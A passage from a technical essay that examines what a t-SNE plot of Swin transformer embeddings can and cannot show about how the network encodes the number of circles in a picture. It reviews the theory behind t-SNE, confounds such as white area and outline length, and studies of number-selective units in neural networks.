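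Each step involves every pair of points. The circle pictures have 244,650 pairs, which a computer can handle easily. For much larger data sets, *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (van der Maaten, 2014) presents approximations that can handle millions of points.

The force is also the sum of an attraction that depends on p and a repulsion that depends only on q. Every point repels every other, and only neighbours in the embedding space attract each other. If the pictures of one, two and seven circles formed three groups, and no picture had neighbours outside its own group, the groups would only repel each other on the map. Nothing would draw the pictures of one circle closer to those of two than to those of seven. The attraction can put the clusters in numerical order only if some pictures have neighbours with a different number of circles.

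In its early steps, t-SNE multiplies all the p values by a constant α, a trick called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used α = 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) reports that van der Maaten's later version used 12 for the first 250 steps, and that 12 has become the usual value. The stronger attraction draws clusters into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clusters can move past each other before the map settles.

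The final map also depends on the starting positions, because gradient descent stops at one of many local minima, arrangements that no small step can improve even though better ones exist. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) applied t-SNE to 7,000 points sampled from a circle with a little noise. The map was a tangled curve when they started from random positions, but a circle when they started from the first two principal components.

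The same effect appeared in three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells each. Distances on the map correlated with distances in the data at 0.18 to 0.36 with a random start and at 0.28 to 0.66 with a PCA start. Positions on maps of random subsamples correlated with positions on the map of the full data at 0.06 to 0.33 with random starts and at 0.92 to 0.98 with PCA starts.

Kobak and Berens argue that a random start imposes a structure on the map just as a PCA start does, but an arbitrary one, since the layout of the clusters then depends largely on the random numbers. Scikit-learn's current *TSNE* page gives PCA as the default start, while its older *sklearn.manifold.TSNE* page gives a random one. Kajić and Nematzadeh don't say which software or starting positions they used. If they used a PCA start, the numerical order in their figure may already have been visible in the first two principal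 components, and t-SNE may only have preserved it. If they used a random start, the order came from the attraction between neighbours or from luck.

### How t-SNE differs from PCA

PCA can also produce a two-dimensional picture by itself, if one keeps only the first two directions. Kobak and Berens compared the two methods on simulated data with fifteen clusters in three larger groups. PCA showed the three groups but no clusters within them. With default settings and a random start, t-SNE showed all fifteen clusters, five of which overlapped as they should, but scattered the separate ones arbitrarily. Three measures, for which 1 is a perfect score, reflect this:

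| Measure | PCA | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each point's 10 nearest neighbours that stay among its 10 nearest | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Share of each cluster's 4 nearest clusters that stay among its 4 nearest | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation between original distances and map distances | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The second measure is the most relevant to the Swin figure, because the claim there is about which clusters are next to each other. On that measure, default t-SNE did far worse than PCA, although initializing it with PCA improved its score markedly.

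Unlike t-SNE, PCA also provides a fixed linear map. Given W and m, anyone can calculate the position of a new picture, and each axis is a weighted sum of activations. If the number of circles increased steadily along a PCA axis, that axis would be a linear readout of number. t-SNE provides no such formula, only a list of positions for these 700 pictures, so adding a picture means running the method again or using a workaround. Kobak and Berens place a new point at the median map position of its ten nearest neighbours in the original data, which works only if the data already contain similar points. A variant called parametric t-SNE trains a separate neural network to calculate map positions.

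The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning. The loss function depends only on distances between points, so rotating or mirroring the map does not change the loss. A point's horizontal position does not correspond to any quantity in the embedding, and a classification head could not use it to tell few circles from many.

Researchers run t-SNE on saved activations, outside the network, so it doesn't change the network's weights or answers. They add the labels only at the end, to colour the dots. Without colours, the Swin figure would be 700 identical dots, and a reader could see clumps but couldn't tell that they follow the number of circles.

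### Proofs that real clusters appear on the map

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE separates clusters that are compact and far enough apart in the data. Linderman and Steinerberger analysed the early exaggeration phase. They showed that the diameter of each cluster on the map shrinks exponentially, down to a size that depends on how much probability its points share with other clusters. When α is very large and the step size h is very small, repulsion becomes negligible and each step amounts to

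yᵢ ← yᵢ + αh Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(yⱼ − yᵢ)

Every point moves towards its neighbours, so the points of a cluster draw together. This alone does not rule out two clusters shrinking to the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered that extremely unlikely when the points start at random positions, and Arora and colleagues proved that the clusters stay apart.

Their theorem applies to round, well-separated clusters. In a round cluster, most points are about equally far from each other. Each cluster has a typical squared distance b, and a constant γ limits how much the distances within a cluster may vary. No two points in the cluster may have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and each point must have at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b. Points from different clusters must have a squared distance of at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of their two b values, where n is the number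 of points. For 700 points and γ = 0.1, points in different clusters must be at least about 1.3 times as far apart as is typical within a cluster. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 99%, t-SNE places every point on the map at least twice as far from any point of another cluster as from any point of its own.

A round Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions has a radius of about √768 ≈ 28. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires the centres of two such clouds to be only about 768^(1/4) ≈ 5 apart, whereas random linear projections to a plane need a separation on the scale of the radius.

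However, both proofs assume settings that differ from those normally used. In the table, n is the number of points and k is the number of clusters.

| Setting | Linderman and Steinerberger | Arora and colleagues | Common practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration α | About n/10 | Far above k²√n log n, far below n | 12 |
| Step size h | About 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Bandwidth | Any that gives high p within clusters | Set by the distance to the nearest point | Set by perplexity |
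| Steps covered | Early exaggeration only | Early exaggeration only | About 750 more steps follow |

Linderman and Steinerberger note that their theorem also covers the common settings for up to about 20,000 points. But it also requires the product of α, h and the sum of a point's p values within its cluster to be at most 0.9. In well-clustered data this sum is about 1/n on average, so for 700 points the product is 12 × 200 / 700 ≈ 3.4, which is over the limit. The theorem of Arora and colleagues does not apply to the circle pictures either. With seven clusters and 700 points, it requires α to be both far above 8,500 and far below 700. The lower bound stays above the upper one until there are about 400,000 points. t-SNE may still work on 700 pictures, but no theorem guarantees the result.

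It is also unclear how much the later steps change the map. In an example with 10,000 handwritten digits, Linderman and Steinerberger found that the early phase did essentially all the clustering. But *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) reports that, in experiments with points on high-dimensional spheres, the map right after the early phase differed significantly from the final one. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes the guarantees as covering only "true positives" and proves that one cannot infer from a map how well separated the clusters in the data are.

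Neither theorem guarantees that the clusters will be in the right order. Arora and colleagues prove that the clusters stay apart by showing that the cluster centres hardly move from their random starting positions. Seven perfectly separated number clusters would therefore appear as seven clumps in a random arrangement, at least at the end of the early phase.

The clusters in the Swin figure overlap, so a better comparison is with data that form a continuous line. Linderman and Steinerberger tested t-SNE on points along a straight line in three dimensions. With default settings and a random start, t-SNE tangled the line, and the later steps could not untangle it. With a much larger α and a smaller step size, t-SNE recovered the line from a random start.

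## What an ordered t-SNE plot shows and what it cannot show

The Swin t-SNE figure is good evidence that pictures with the same number of circles are neighbours in the embedding space. It is limited evidence that clusters of adjacent numbers lie side by side there, and almost no evidence that the clusters are far apart.

The claim about neighbours is the safest because t-SNE does not use the number labels. If nothing in the embeddings correlated with number, each clump on the map would contain dots of all seven colours. Preserving neighbours is also what t-SNE does best. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on four datasets and found that t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours.

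The arrangement of the clusters is weaker evidence, since it concerns the positions of seven groups and not the neighbours of 700 pictures. De Bodt and colleagues advise anyone who publishes a t-SNE plot with clearly separated clusters to warn readers that the clusters' relative placement may mean nothing. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) use earlier benchmarks and user studies to rate t-SNE as suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but not for judging how far apart clusters are or how well labelled classes separate. For those judgements, they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve all distances.

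### Why the gaps between clusters say so little

Bergam and colleagues trace the problem with distances to a simple cancellation. Suppose every squared distance in the data grows by the same constant C. In the formula for p(j|i), each exponential then becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the probabilities at each bandwidth are the same as before. The perplexity is therefore unchanged, and t-SNE sets the same bandwidth. The table shows this for a picture with two neighbours, a bandwidth of 1 and C = 100.

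| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 1 and 4 | 101 and 104 |
| Distances | 1 and 2 | 10.05 and 10.20 |
| Ratio of distances | 2 | 1.01 |
| Exponentials | 0.607 and 0.135 | 1.17 × 10⁻²² and 2.61 × 10⁻²³ |
| Probabilities | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.82 and 0.18 |

In the original data, one neighbour is twice as far away as the other. After the shift, the two are almost equally far away, but t-SNE's probabilities are the same, so it draws the same map if it begins from the same starting positions.

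Such a shift is always possible if the space has enough dimensions. If each picture moves √50 along a new axis of its own, the squared distance between any two pictures grows by 50 + 50 = 100. Bergam and colleagues show that n points never need more than n − 1 dimensions for this. The 700 circle pictures therefore need at most 699, and Swin's final embedding has 768.

Their Theorem 3 states the consequence using the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well clusters separate. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that hardly separate. If every distance within clusters were 1 and every distance between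 them 2, the score would be 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance would lower it to 0.015.

The theorem shows that for any dataset with a defined score and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose score is ε times the original. t-SNE has exactly the same possible final maps for both datasets, at every perplexity. Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for 2,638 blood cells. Its map was practically indistinguishable from that of the real cells, although the clusters in the impostor data were much less separated.

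Kajić and Nematzadeh applied PCA first, which breaks the exact equality but does not remove the problem. In tests on 1,000 points from two 100-dimensional Gaussian clouds, Bergam and colleagues added a PCA step and still got similar maps from datasets with very different silhouette scores.

The same exaggeration occurs in real data. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 3,450 human genotypes and noted that a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one ancestry cluster rather than between the two. A picture whose embedding lies halfway between those for three and four circles could likewise appear inside one of the two clusters, making the gap look cleaner than it is.

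### How small changes can redraw the map

Datasets with nearly the same distances can also have completely different t-SNE maps. If we shrink two datasets with completely different maps and add the same constant to all their squared distances, all points within each dataset become almost equally far apart, so the two sets of distances nearly agree. Yet each dataset keeps its own map, because t-SNE cancels out both changes. Bergam and colleagues prove (Theorem 5) that for any two maps t-SNE can produce, there are two datasets that produce them and whose corresponding squared distances differ by as small a percentage as one likes. In their demonstration with 200 points at nearly equal distances, changes of at most 1% gave strikingly different maps.

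In principle, t-SNE could put the clusters in numerical order for one set of distances and shuffle them for an almost identical set. This can happen only when the embeddings are nearly equidistant, which is common in high-dimensional data. It may be less likely with Swin's embeddings, which probably vary mostly along a few directions because the network was trained on two labels. Kajić and Nematzadeh published no distances that would show whether Swin's embeddings are nearly equidistant.

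A single added point can do similar damage. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. If points are nearly equidistant, the distance from each point to their mean is only about 0.7 times the distance between points. The new point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost all of them and takes much of the probability that had held the clusters together. A PCA plot of the same data barely changed. With 2,225 BBC news articles, it took 220 added points to halve the map's silhouette score.

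t-SNE maps also hide far outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that in a large dataset no final t-SNE map can separate one point from the rest by much more than 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however remote the point is in the data. In practice the separation rarely exceeded 0.2 diameters. This happens because every point has a guaranteed minimum share of the total probability, which pulls even a remote point towards the others. In a sample of 5,050 bank transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent transactions in with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them apart. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless list finding outliers among the tasks that t-SNE suits, based on a user study. The theorem is compatible with using t-SNE to find mild outliers, but not with using it to judge how extreme an outlier is.

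One possible cause of the failed transfer is that Constant Size pictures are far from the training pictures in the embedding space. Even a t-SNE map of both types together would be a poor way to test this.

### A better score can mean a worse picture

Li and Mossel show that a t-SNE map need not be trustworthy even if it has a very low cost C, the mismatch that t-SNE minimises. If all points in the data are equally far apart, all the p values are equal, and the cost is zero only if all the q values are equal too. This requires the points on the map to be equally far apart as well. On a plane, more than three points can meet that condition only if they all sit on the same spot, so the best possible map is a single dot.

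That is an extreme case, but Li and Mossel prove something similar for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, assuming a fixed bandwidth and enough dimensions. The map that minimizes the t-SNE objective puts nearly all the points in one tiny ball. A readable map of such data must therefore be either a local minimum or a picture of structure at a very small scale. Li and Mossel suggest that t-SNE may work in practice by finding good local minima of an objective that is not itself good.

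Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found the same mismatch in real data. In five datasets with clear clusters, from sensor records to simulated particle collisions, the clusters were visible as blocks in the matrix of p values but not on the t-SNE maps, even after 10,000 steps. Three of the maps each looked like a single diamond full of small fragments, and trying perplexities from 10 to 150 on those datasets did not help. Better optimisers often reached a lower loss without showing the clusters, whereas a different method showed them clearly in maps with a higher t-SNE loss.

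The smallest of those datasets has 58,000 points, so the problem may be milder with 700. Still, it could explain why ResNet's plots showed less order than Swin's. ResNet's embeddings may be less ordered, or t-SNE may have failed to show their order.

### What the theorems leave standing

The claim about the Swin figure is mainly about order, which an impostor dataset preserves, because adding the same constant to all squared distances never changes which of two distances is larger. If a picture of three circles is closer to a picture of four than to one of six, it remains so in every impostor. Bergam and colleagues stress that the distances change dramatically but the ranking of neighbours is identical.

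Number also remains linearly decodable. The construction with one new axis per picture keeps the original coordinates, so a weighted sum that recovered number before can give the new axes zero weight and recover it equally well. A low silhouette score therefore does not mean that the information about number is gone.

The cancellation can be useful because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE cancels any amount added equally to all of them. In experiments with two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues found that the map hardly changed while the distances became more alike. If the positions of the circles act like such noise in Swin's embeddings, t-SNE could show an order by number that is barely detectable in the raw distances.

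This defence shows that Theorem 3 does not undermine the claim about order, but not that a map displays the order of clusters correctly. A direct test is to take random triplets of points and measure how often the map preserves which of two points is closer to the third. Guessing would give 50%. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) reports that t-SNE scored 74% on a set of 400 face photographs and 70% on 1,400 photographs of objects, so more than a quarter of the comparisons were wrong in each set.

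The best evidence for order in the Swin figure is the greater overlap between clusters of consecutive numbers. Where the clusters for three and four overlap, pictures of three circles probably have pictures of four among their nearest neighbours, and t-SNE preserves nearest neighbours comparatively well. Seven separate clusters in order would be weaker evidence, though they would look more impressive, because the positions of separate clusters could be arbitrary.

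### Chains, arcs and broken lines

Suppose each picture's neighbours show the same number of circles, one more or one fewer. Attraction then links the clusters for consecutive numbers from one to seven, while repulsion pushes apart clusters that aren't linked, so the clusters tend to form a chain. The chain may be straight or curved, because t-SNE's loss depends mostly on the links and much less on how the chain bends.

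The bend is meaningless. If seven clusters are evenly spaced along a 270-degree arc, the cluster for one is closer to the cluster for seven than to the cluster for four. A reader who measured straight across the map would conclude that one circle looks more like seven circles than like four. De Bodt and colleagues warn that multidimensional scaling and related methods can produce horseshoe shapes that reflect nothing in the data. PCA is equivalent to classical multidimensional scaling, so a t-SNE map that starts from PCA can begin with an arch.

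t-SNE can also break a chain. In *ActUp* (2023), t-SNE and a related method, UMAP, failed to unroll 10,000 points on a rolled-up sheet when their layouts started from random positions. Like t-SNE, UMAP pulls neighbours together and pushes all points apart, but by default it starts from Laplacian eigenmaps, a layout calculated from the graph of nearest neighbours. Kobak and Linderman found that UMAP preserves global structure as poorly as t-SNE when both start at random, and that the two perform equally well from an informative start. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) attributes UMAP's dependence on its starting layout to its local updates, which can refine an existing global arrangement but cannot create one.

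The break may look like a real gap. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, a randomly initialised UMAP plot of blood cells put two groups of natural killer cells on opposite sides of another large cluster. The two groups shared many neighbours in the data, so the gap between them was an artefact. If this happened to the pictures of four circles, the number line would appear to have a gap in the middle and a separate piece elsewhere.

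Perplexity also affects the chain. If it is too low, the chain breaks into separate islands. If it is very high, the borders blur, and in their tests Yang and colleagues got one big clump. Li and Mossel prove that when perplexity is n − 1 or more, the best map is again a single dot.

A t-SNE plot can fail to show a known order in the data. De Bodt and colleagues mapped 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue, sampled at ages from 0 to 120 days. The first component of Laplacian eigenmaps corresponded to developmental time, but the t-SNE map of the same cells emphasised separate clusters and did not show the continuous development.

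t-SNE thus seems more prone to break up an order than to invent one. This counts in favour of the Swin figure, and it makes the plots without visible order less informative.

### What colour and selection add

Chance alone can put seven clusters in numerical order. Seven clusters along a line have 7! = 5,040 possible sequences, and two of them are in order (ascending and descending), so a random sequence has a 1 in 2,520 chance of being ordered. With 720 possible plots to choose from, the probability of finding at least one ordered plot would be about 25% if the plots were independent.

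Training makes the full order much more likely to appear by chance. The labels push pictures of one and two circles towards one end and pictures of six and seven towards the other. If that separation carries over to the new type of picture, and three, four and five fall somewhere between, only 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 sequences remain. One of these is in perfect order, so about 30 of the 720 plots would show it by chance. The ordered pattern appeared in more than one of the real plots, but its frequency can't be compared with these figures without a count.

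The real arrangements are also not neat lines. A reader who knows that the colours stand for one to seven will look for a path that connects them and may overlook a cluster that sits slightly off it. De Bodt and colleagues mention the clustering illusion, the tendency to see groups in random scatter, and cite evidence that people prefer plots in which classes separate well. They recommend colouring the same map by several variables to see which ones shape it. For the Constant Size pictures, colouring by white area would show the same gradient as colouring by number.

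Studies that use t-SNE typically omit settings, as the circle experiment did. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, 75 of which used t-SNE. Nearly all the studies left out settings such as perplexity and the random seed, and 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use such plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations. De Bodt and colleagues want researchers to use two-dimensional maps only to generate hypotheses, and then to test those hypotheses independently.

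### Checks that would turn the picture into evidence

The simplest check is to draw the map many times, with different random starts and perplexities such as 10, 30, 100 and 200, and count how often the numbers come out in order. The starts have to be random because a PCA start makes the outcome reproducible, as Kobak and Berens note, so ten identical maps would count as one observation. Repeating the analysis on all ten networks trained on Constant Area would be more informative, since it would show whether the order depends on one particular set of starting weights.

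An easy way to check neighbours without a map is to find each picture's ten nearest pictures in the full 768-dimensional space and count how many show the same number of circles. The share expected by chance is 99 out of 699, or 14%. One can then count how many of the remaining neighbours have exactly one circle more or fewer. If the numbers were unordered, this share would be about 29%, because 12 of the 42 ordered pairs of different numbers are adjacent. A much higher share would support the claim that adjacent numbers lie side by side, and neither PCA nor t-SNE could have distorted it.

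A rank correlation between number and position would test the order as a whole, but the position must not be a coordinate of the t-SNE map. If seven clusters lie in perfect order along three quarters of a circle, the correlation between number and horizontal position can be zero or about 0.9, depending on how the map is rotated. Better choices are the position along the first principal component or the first component of Laplacian eigenmaps, neither of which uses the labels. Researchers can also compare the distances between the average embeddings of the seven numbers with the differences between the numbers, and the 21 distances fit in a small table. If they instead choose the direction that best fits the number labels, they have built a probe and need to test it on pictures they did not use to fit it.

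Repeating every step with the same 700 pictures and an untrained Swin would provide the missing control. If the numbers form an equally clear chain in the resulting plot, the order in the published figure is no evidence that training taught the network anything about number.

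## Whether the clusters are ordered by number or by another quantity

Even if better checks confirmed that the clusters are ordered in the full 768-dimensional space, the first premise would still need an argument that they are ordered by number. All the plotted pictures come from the Constant Size set, where several other quantities increase with the number of circles.

### What else varies with the number of circles

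Every circle in a Constant Size picture has a radius of 20 pixels. It covers π × 20² ≈ 1,257 pixels and has an outline of 2π × 20 ≈ 126 pixels. For n circles that do not overlap,

total white area ≈ 1,257n

total outline ≈ 126n

Total white area and total outline are both proportional to n, so the clusters would appear in the same order whether the network had encoded number or either of these quantities. Kajić and Nematzadeh mention that white area grows with number in this set, but they do not apply the point to their plot. This ambiguity is an inference from the design of the pictures, and it would remain even in a map without t-SNE's distortions.

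The other sets remove one of these links and create another. If n equal circles share a fixed total area A, each has area πr² = A/n, so r = √(A/(πn)) and the radius falls as 1/√n. If they share a fixed total circumference C, each has circumference 2πr = C/n, so r = C/(2πn), and both the radius and the total white area fall as 1/n.

| Stimulus type | Radius varies as | Total white area varies as | Total outline varies as |
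|---|---|---|---|
| Constant Size | Fixed | n | n |
| Constant Area | 1/√n | Fixed | √n |
| Constant Circumference | 1/n | 1/n | Fixed |

In every row, the number of circles equals the total area divided by the area of one circle. Testolin and colleagues write this in logarithms:

log n = log(total area) − log(item area)

If n changes, total area, item area or both must change too, so no set of equal circles can separate number from both. If an embedding carried the logarithms of total area and item area as two separate activations, a probe that weighted them by 1 and −1 would recover the logarithm of number in every set, even though neither activation tracked number. Constant Size pictures cannot be used to test whether an embedding carries the logarithm of item area, because item area never changes in them.

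The derivation rules out radius alone as the explanation of the order in the plot. The Swin in the figure trained on Constant Area pictures, where it could have used the radius of a single circle to distinguish few from many. If its embeddings had encoded only radius, the Constant Size pictures would have formed one unordered cloud, so the order must come from something that differs between those pictures.

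White area could produce the ordering, although it was useless in training. Swin's final embedding is an average over the 49 positions of its last grid, so a feature's responses to white at each position add up over the whole image. Total outline length is a stronger alternative to number. It rose by a factor of 2.6 from one circle to seven in the training pictures, so training could have favoured features sensitive to it, and it rises sevenfold in the plotted pictures.

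Outline was also the closest match after number in the comparison task of Testolin and colleagues. They tested adults and 144 networks that had learned to model pictures of dots without labels, to which they added a linear classifier trained to pick the larger number. From each person's or network's choices, they estimated which mixture of number, dot size and spacing drove the decisions. They then measured the angle between this mixture and each visual property, where a smaller angle means a closer match.

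| | Angle to number | Angle to total outline |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after 1 pass through the pictures | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

In the barely trained networks, the classifier's choices followed outline more closely than number, although it had learned from correct number labels.

### Embedding several stimulus types together

Passing pictures of several stimulus types through the same trained network and comparing their embeddings would decide whether the clusters are ordered by number or by another quantity. If number produces the order, pictures of three small circles should lie near pictures of three large ones.

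Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed area and the fixed circumference both match those of four circles of radius 20. One can then calculate how many circles of radius 20 have the same amount of white, or the same length of outline, as any other picture:

| Circles in the picture | Constant Area, matched by white area | Constant Area, matched by outline | Constant Circumference, matched by white area | Constant Circumference, matched by outline |
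|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 4 |

If total white area orders the embeddings, all the Constant Area pictures should lie near the Constant Size cluster for four circles, and the Constant Circumference pictures should be in reverse order, with those containing more circles nearer the clusters for fewer. If total circumference orders them, the Constant Area pictures should be in the right order but bunched between the clusters for two and five. Only ordering by number would place the pictures in both sets near the Constant Size clusters with the same number of circles.

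The result could be less clear on a t-SNE map. Pictures of different types also differ in other ways, so each type might form its own cluster even if number is encoded the same way in all of them. A simple remedy is to find, for each Constant Area picture, the nearest Constant Size picture in the full embedding space instead of on the map. The table then gives the number of circles each hypothesis predicts in that neighbour.

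D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, ran a test of this kind on a different sort of network, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress a picture into a short list of numbers, here 256, and to reconstruct the picture from them. They trained it without number labels on pictures of 1 to 50 squares of mixed sizes. They then embedded new pictures in which all the squares had the same edge length, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 pixels. Fifty of the smallest squares have the same total area as two of the largest, 800 pixels, so these pictures would be close together if the embedding were ordered by area.

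On a plot of the first two principal components, the pictures formed five partly separate bands, one for each size, and each band ran from 1 to 50. Clusters for the same number did not merge across sizes, but the pictures did not fall into a single order by area either. The embeddings seem to encode number and size along partly different directions. This counts as success if the only question is whether a readout could recover number from pictures of any size.

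This result is weaker evidence that a fixed readout would work across sizes, because D'Amato and colleagues froze the autoencoder but retrained the readouts for the new pictures. Average errors were 1.8 to 2.7 items, depending on size. In the version of the network that could encode the least information, the bands were less distinct, and number estimates failed when the squares were very small. Training on pictures that vary in both number and size therefore does not guarantee that an embedding will separate the two.

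Testolin and colleagues used almost the same plotting method as the circle experiment, PCA followed by t-SNE, on one of their own networks. They compared small sets of 7 to 12 dots with large sets of 16 to 28. When the large sets also had larger values for dot size and spacing, the two groups formed clearly separate clusters, even after a single pass through the training pictures. When the large sets had smaller values for both, the clusters almost disappeared in the network trained for one pass but mostly remained in the fully trained one.

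Their measure of size is total area multiplied by item area, which rises sevenfold from one circle to seven in the Constant Size set. The Swin figure therefore shows pictures in which size increases with number, the condition that most favours clusters. Plotting the same network's responses to Constant Circumference pictures would have been a harder test, because total area and circle size both fall as number rises in that set.

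Testolin and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which does not rely on a t-SNE map, to test which properties organised the embeddings. They averaged the activations for each of 27 combinations of number, size and spacing and measured how dissimilar every pair of averages was. They then correlated these dissimilarities separately with the differences in number, total outline and other properties. After full training, the correlation was 0.33 for both number and total outline, and 0.30 for the area of the smallest convex shape enclosing the dots. The network's readout followed number closely, but its embeddings were organised about as much by outline as by number.

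### Number-selective units

Earlier researchers looked for number in the individual units of a layer. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to recognise objects in photographs and then showed it 336 pictures of 1 to 30 items. One of the three sets of pictures had dots of random size and spacing, another kept total area and density equal across numbers, and the third had items of various shapes within an outer boundary of equal area.

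A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers but showed no significant effect of the stimulus set, alone or in combination with number. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion. Each responded most to one number and less to others, much like neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. A small network trained on these units' responses judged whether two pictures had the same number of dots with 81% accuracy. Because one stimulus set held area constant, the design partly guards against confusing number with area, a problem that affects the Swin figure.

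In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found number-selective units in an AlexNet after randomly shuffling its filter weights within each layer. Shuffling destroys what the filters detect but keeps the overall distribution of weights that training produced. The result weakens the earlier finding's apparent evidence that learning to recognise objects produces a sense of number. Kim and colleagues published the full study in 2021.

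Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, found an even larger share of selective units, 12.8%, in an untrained network with random weights. They also repeated the original test on the trained network with more pictures. Nasr and colleagues had used seven pictures for each combination of number and set. With 20, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. Zhang and Wu conclude that the original test used far too few pictures for so many units and that the network had no number sense.

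At a significance threshold of 1%, about 376 of the 37,632 units would pass the number part of the test by chance, roughly a tenth of those that Nasr and colleagues found, and adding pictures would not reduce that share. The other part of the test, which requires that properties besides number have no significant effect, explains the figures better than chance does. With few pictures, a unit that responds slightly to dot size or shape can pass because the effect is too small to detect, but adding pictures makes the effect detectable and the unit then fails. The fall to zero suggests that nearly every unit responds to something besides number.

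That result is evidence against dedicated number detectors, but it does not show that the layer as a whole lacks information about number. A weighted sum over many units can cancel out the effect of size even if every unit is sensitive to it. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a later paper in the same line of work, still cites the units in trained and untrained networks as evidence that the number sense comes from mechanisms inherent in vision.

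Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to name the number of items. It was right 95.6% of the time on new pictures like those it was trained on, and 68.4% of its units were selective. About 60% remained selective with 100 pictures per combination. When the items varied in size by 50% more than in training, accuracy fell to 64.2%, and no units remained selective with 100 pictures per combination. Even units that track number well over one range of sizes can stop doing so just outside it. But accuracy stayed high for one, two and four items, which is relevant to an experiment that stops at seven circles.

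### What training adds to an untrained network

If random weights are enough to produce number-selective units, we can only show that training taught a network something about number by comparing it with an untrained copy. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* reports that when AlexNet was shown pictures of real scenes, groups of its units encoded number only after training, possibly because the network first had to separate objects from their background. With plain dots, the difference between trained and untrained networks can be very small.

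Cho and colleagues made the comparison in twelve architectures, including ResNet-50, ViT-Base and Swin-T, both with random weights and after training on ImageNet. Each of their 18,000 pictures showed 1 to 30 white or black dots, in 495 combinations of white and black counts. The pictures came in three versions, with dot size, total area or spatial extent controlled.

The trained AlexNet was less than one percentage point more accurate than the untrained one at picking the picture with more dots. The classifier in that comparison used only 256 number-selective units, chosen by a test like that of Nasr and colleagues. When classifiers used all the activations, accuracy in untrained networks ranged from 58.9% for EfficientNet-B0 to 97.4% for DenseNet121, which did slightly worse after training (96.8%). The baseline varies so much between designs that another untrained network's accuracy could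 not be used as the baseline for Swin.

The effect of training is clearer in the proportion task, where it helped mainly when the easier cue, the number of white dots, was misleading. Suppose one picture has four white dots out of six and the other has five out of ten. The first has the larger proportion of white dots, but the second has more of them. On such pairs, a classifier that had to pick the larger proportion did no better than chance with the untrained AlexNet, and training raised its accuracy by about eleven percentage points. When the white-dot count agreed with the proportion, training raised accuracy only from 76.9% to 78.9%. Cho and colleagues took the idea from studies of children, who also get better at such conflicts with age.

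### The angle and overlap between number and proportion

To explain the improvement, Cho and colleagues measured how the embeddings for number and proportion are arranged. They averaged the activations over all pictures with the same number of dots, regardless of the proportion of white, which gave 30 average embeddings. They then used PCA to find the one or two directions along which these averages vary most. These directions define the number subspace. They built a proportion subspace in the same way from seven levels of proportion.

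The principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in the number subspace and any direction in the proportion subspace. At 0° the two subspaces share a direction, so a change in proportion can look exactly like a change in number. At 90° every number direction is perpendicular to every proportion direction.

Overlap measures how much the groups of embeddings for different combinations of number and proportion cover the same region. For each pair of groups, Cho and colleagues calculated the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for fully separate ones. For two bell curves of equal spread σ whose centres are a distance d apart, it is

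BC = exp(−d² / 8σ²)

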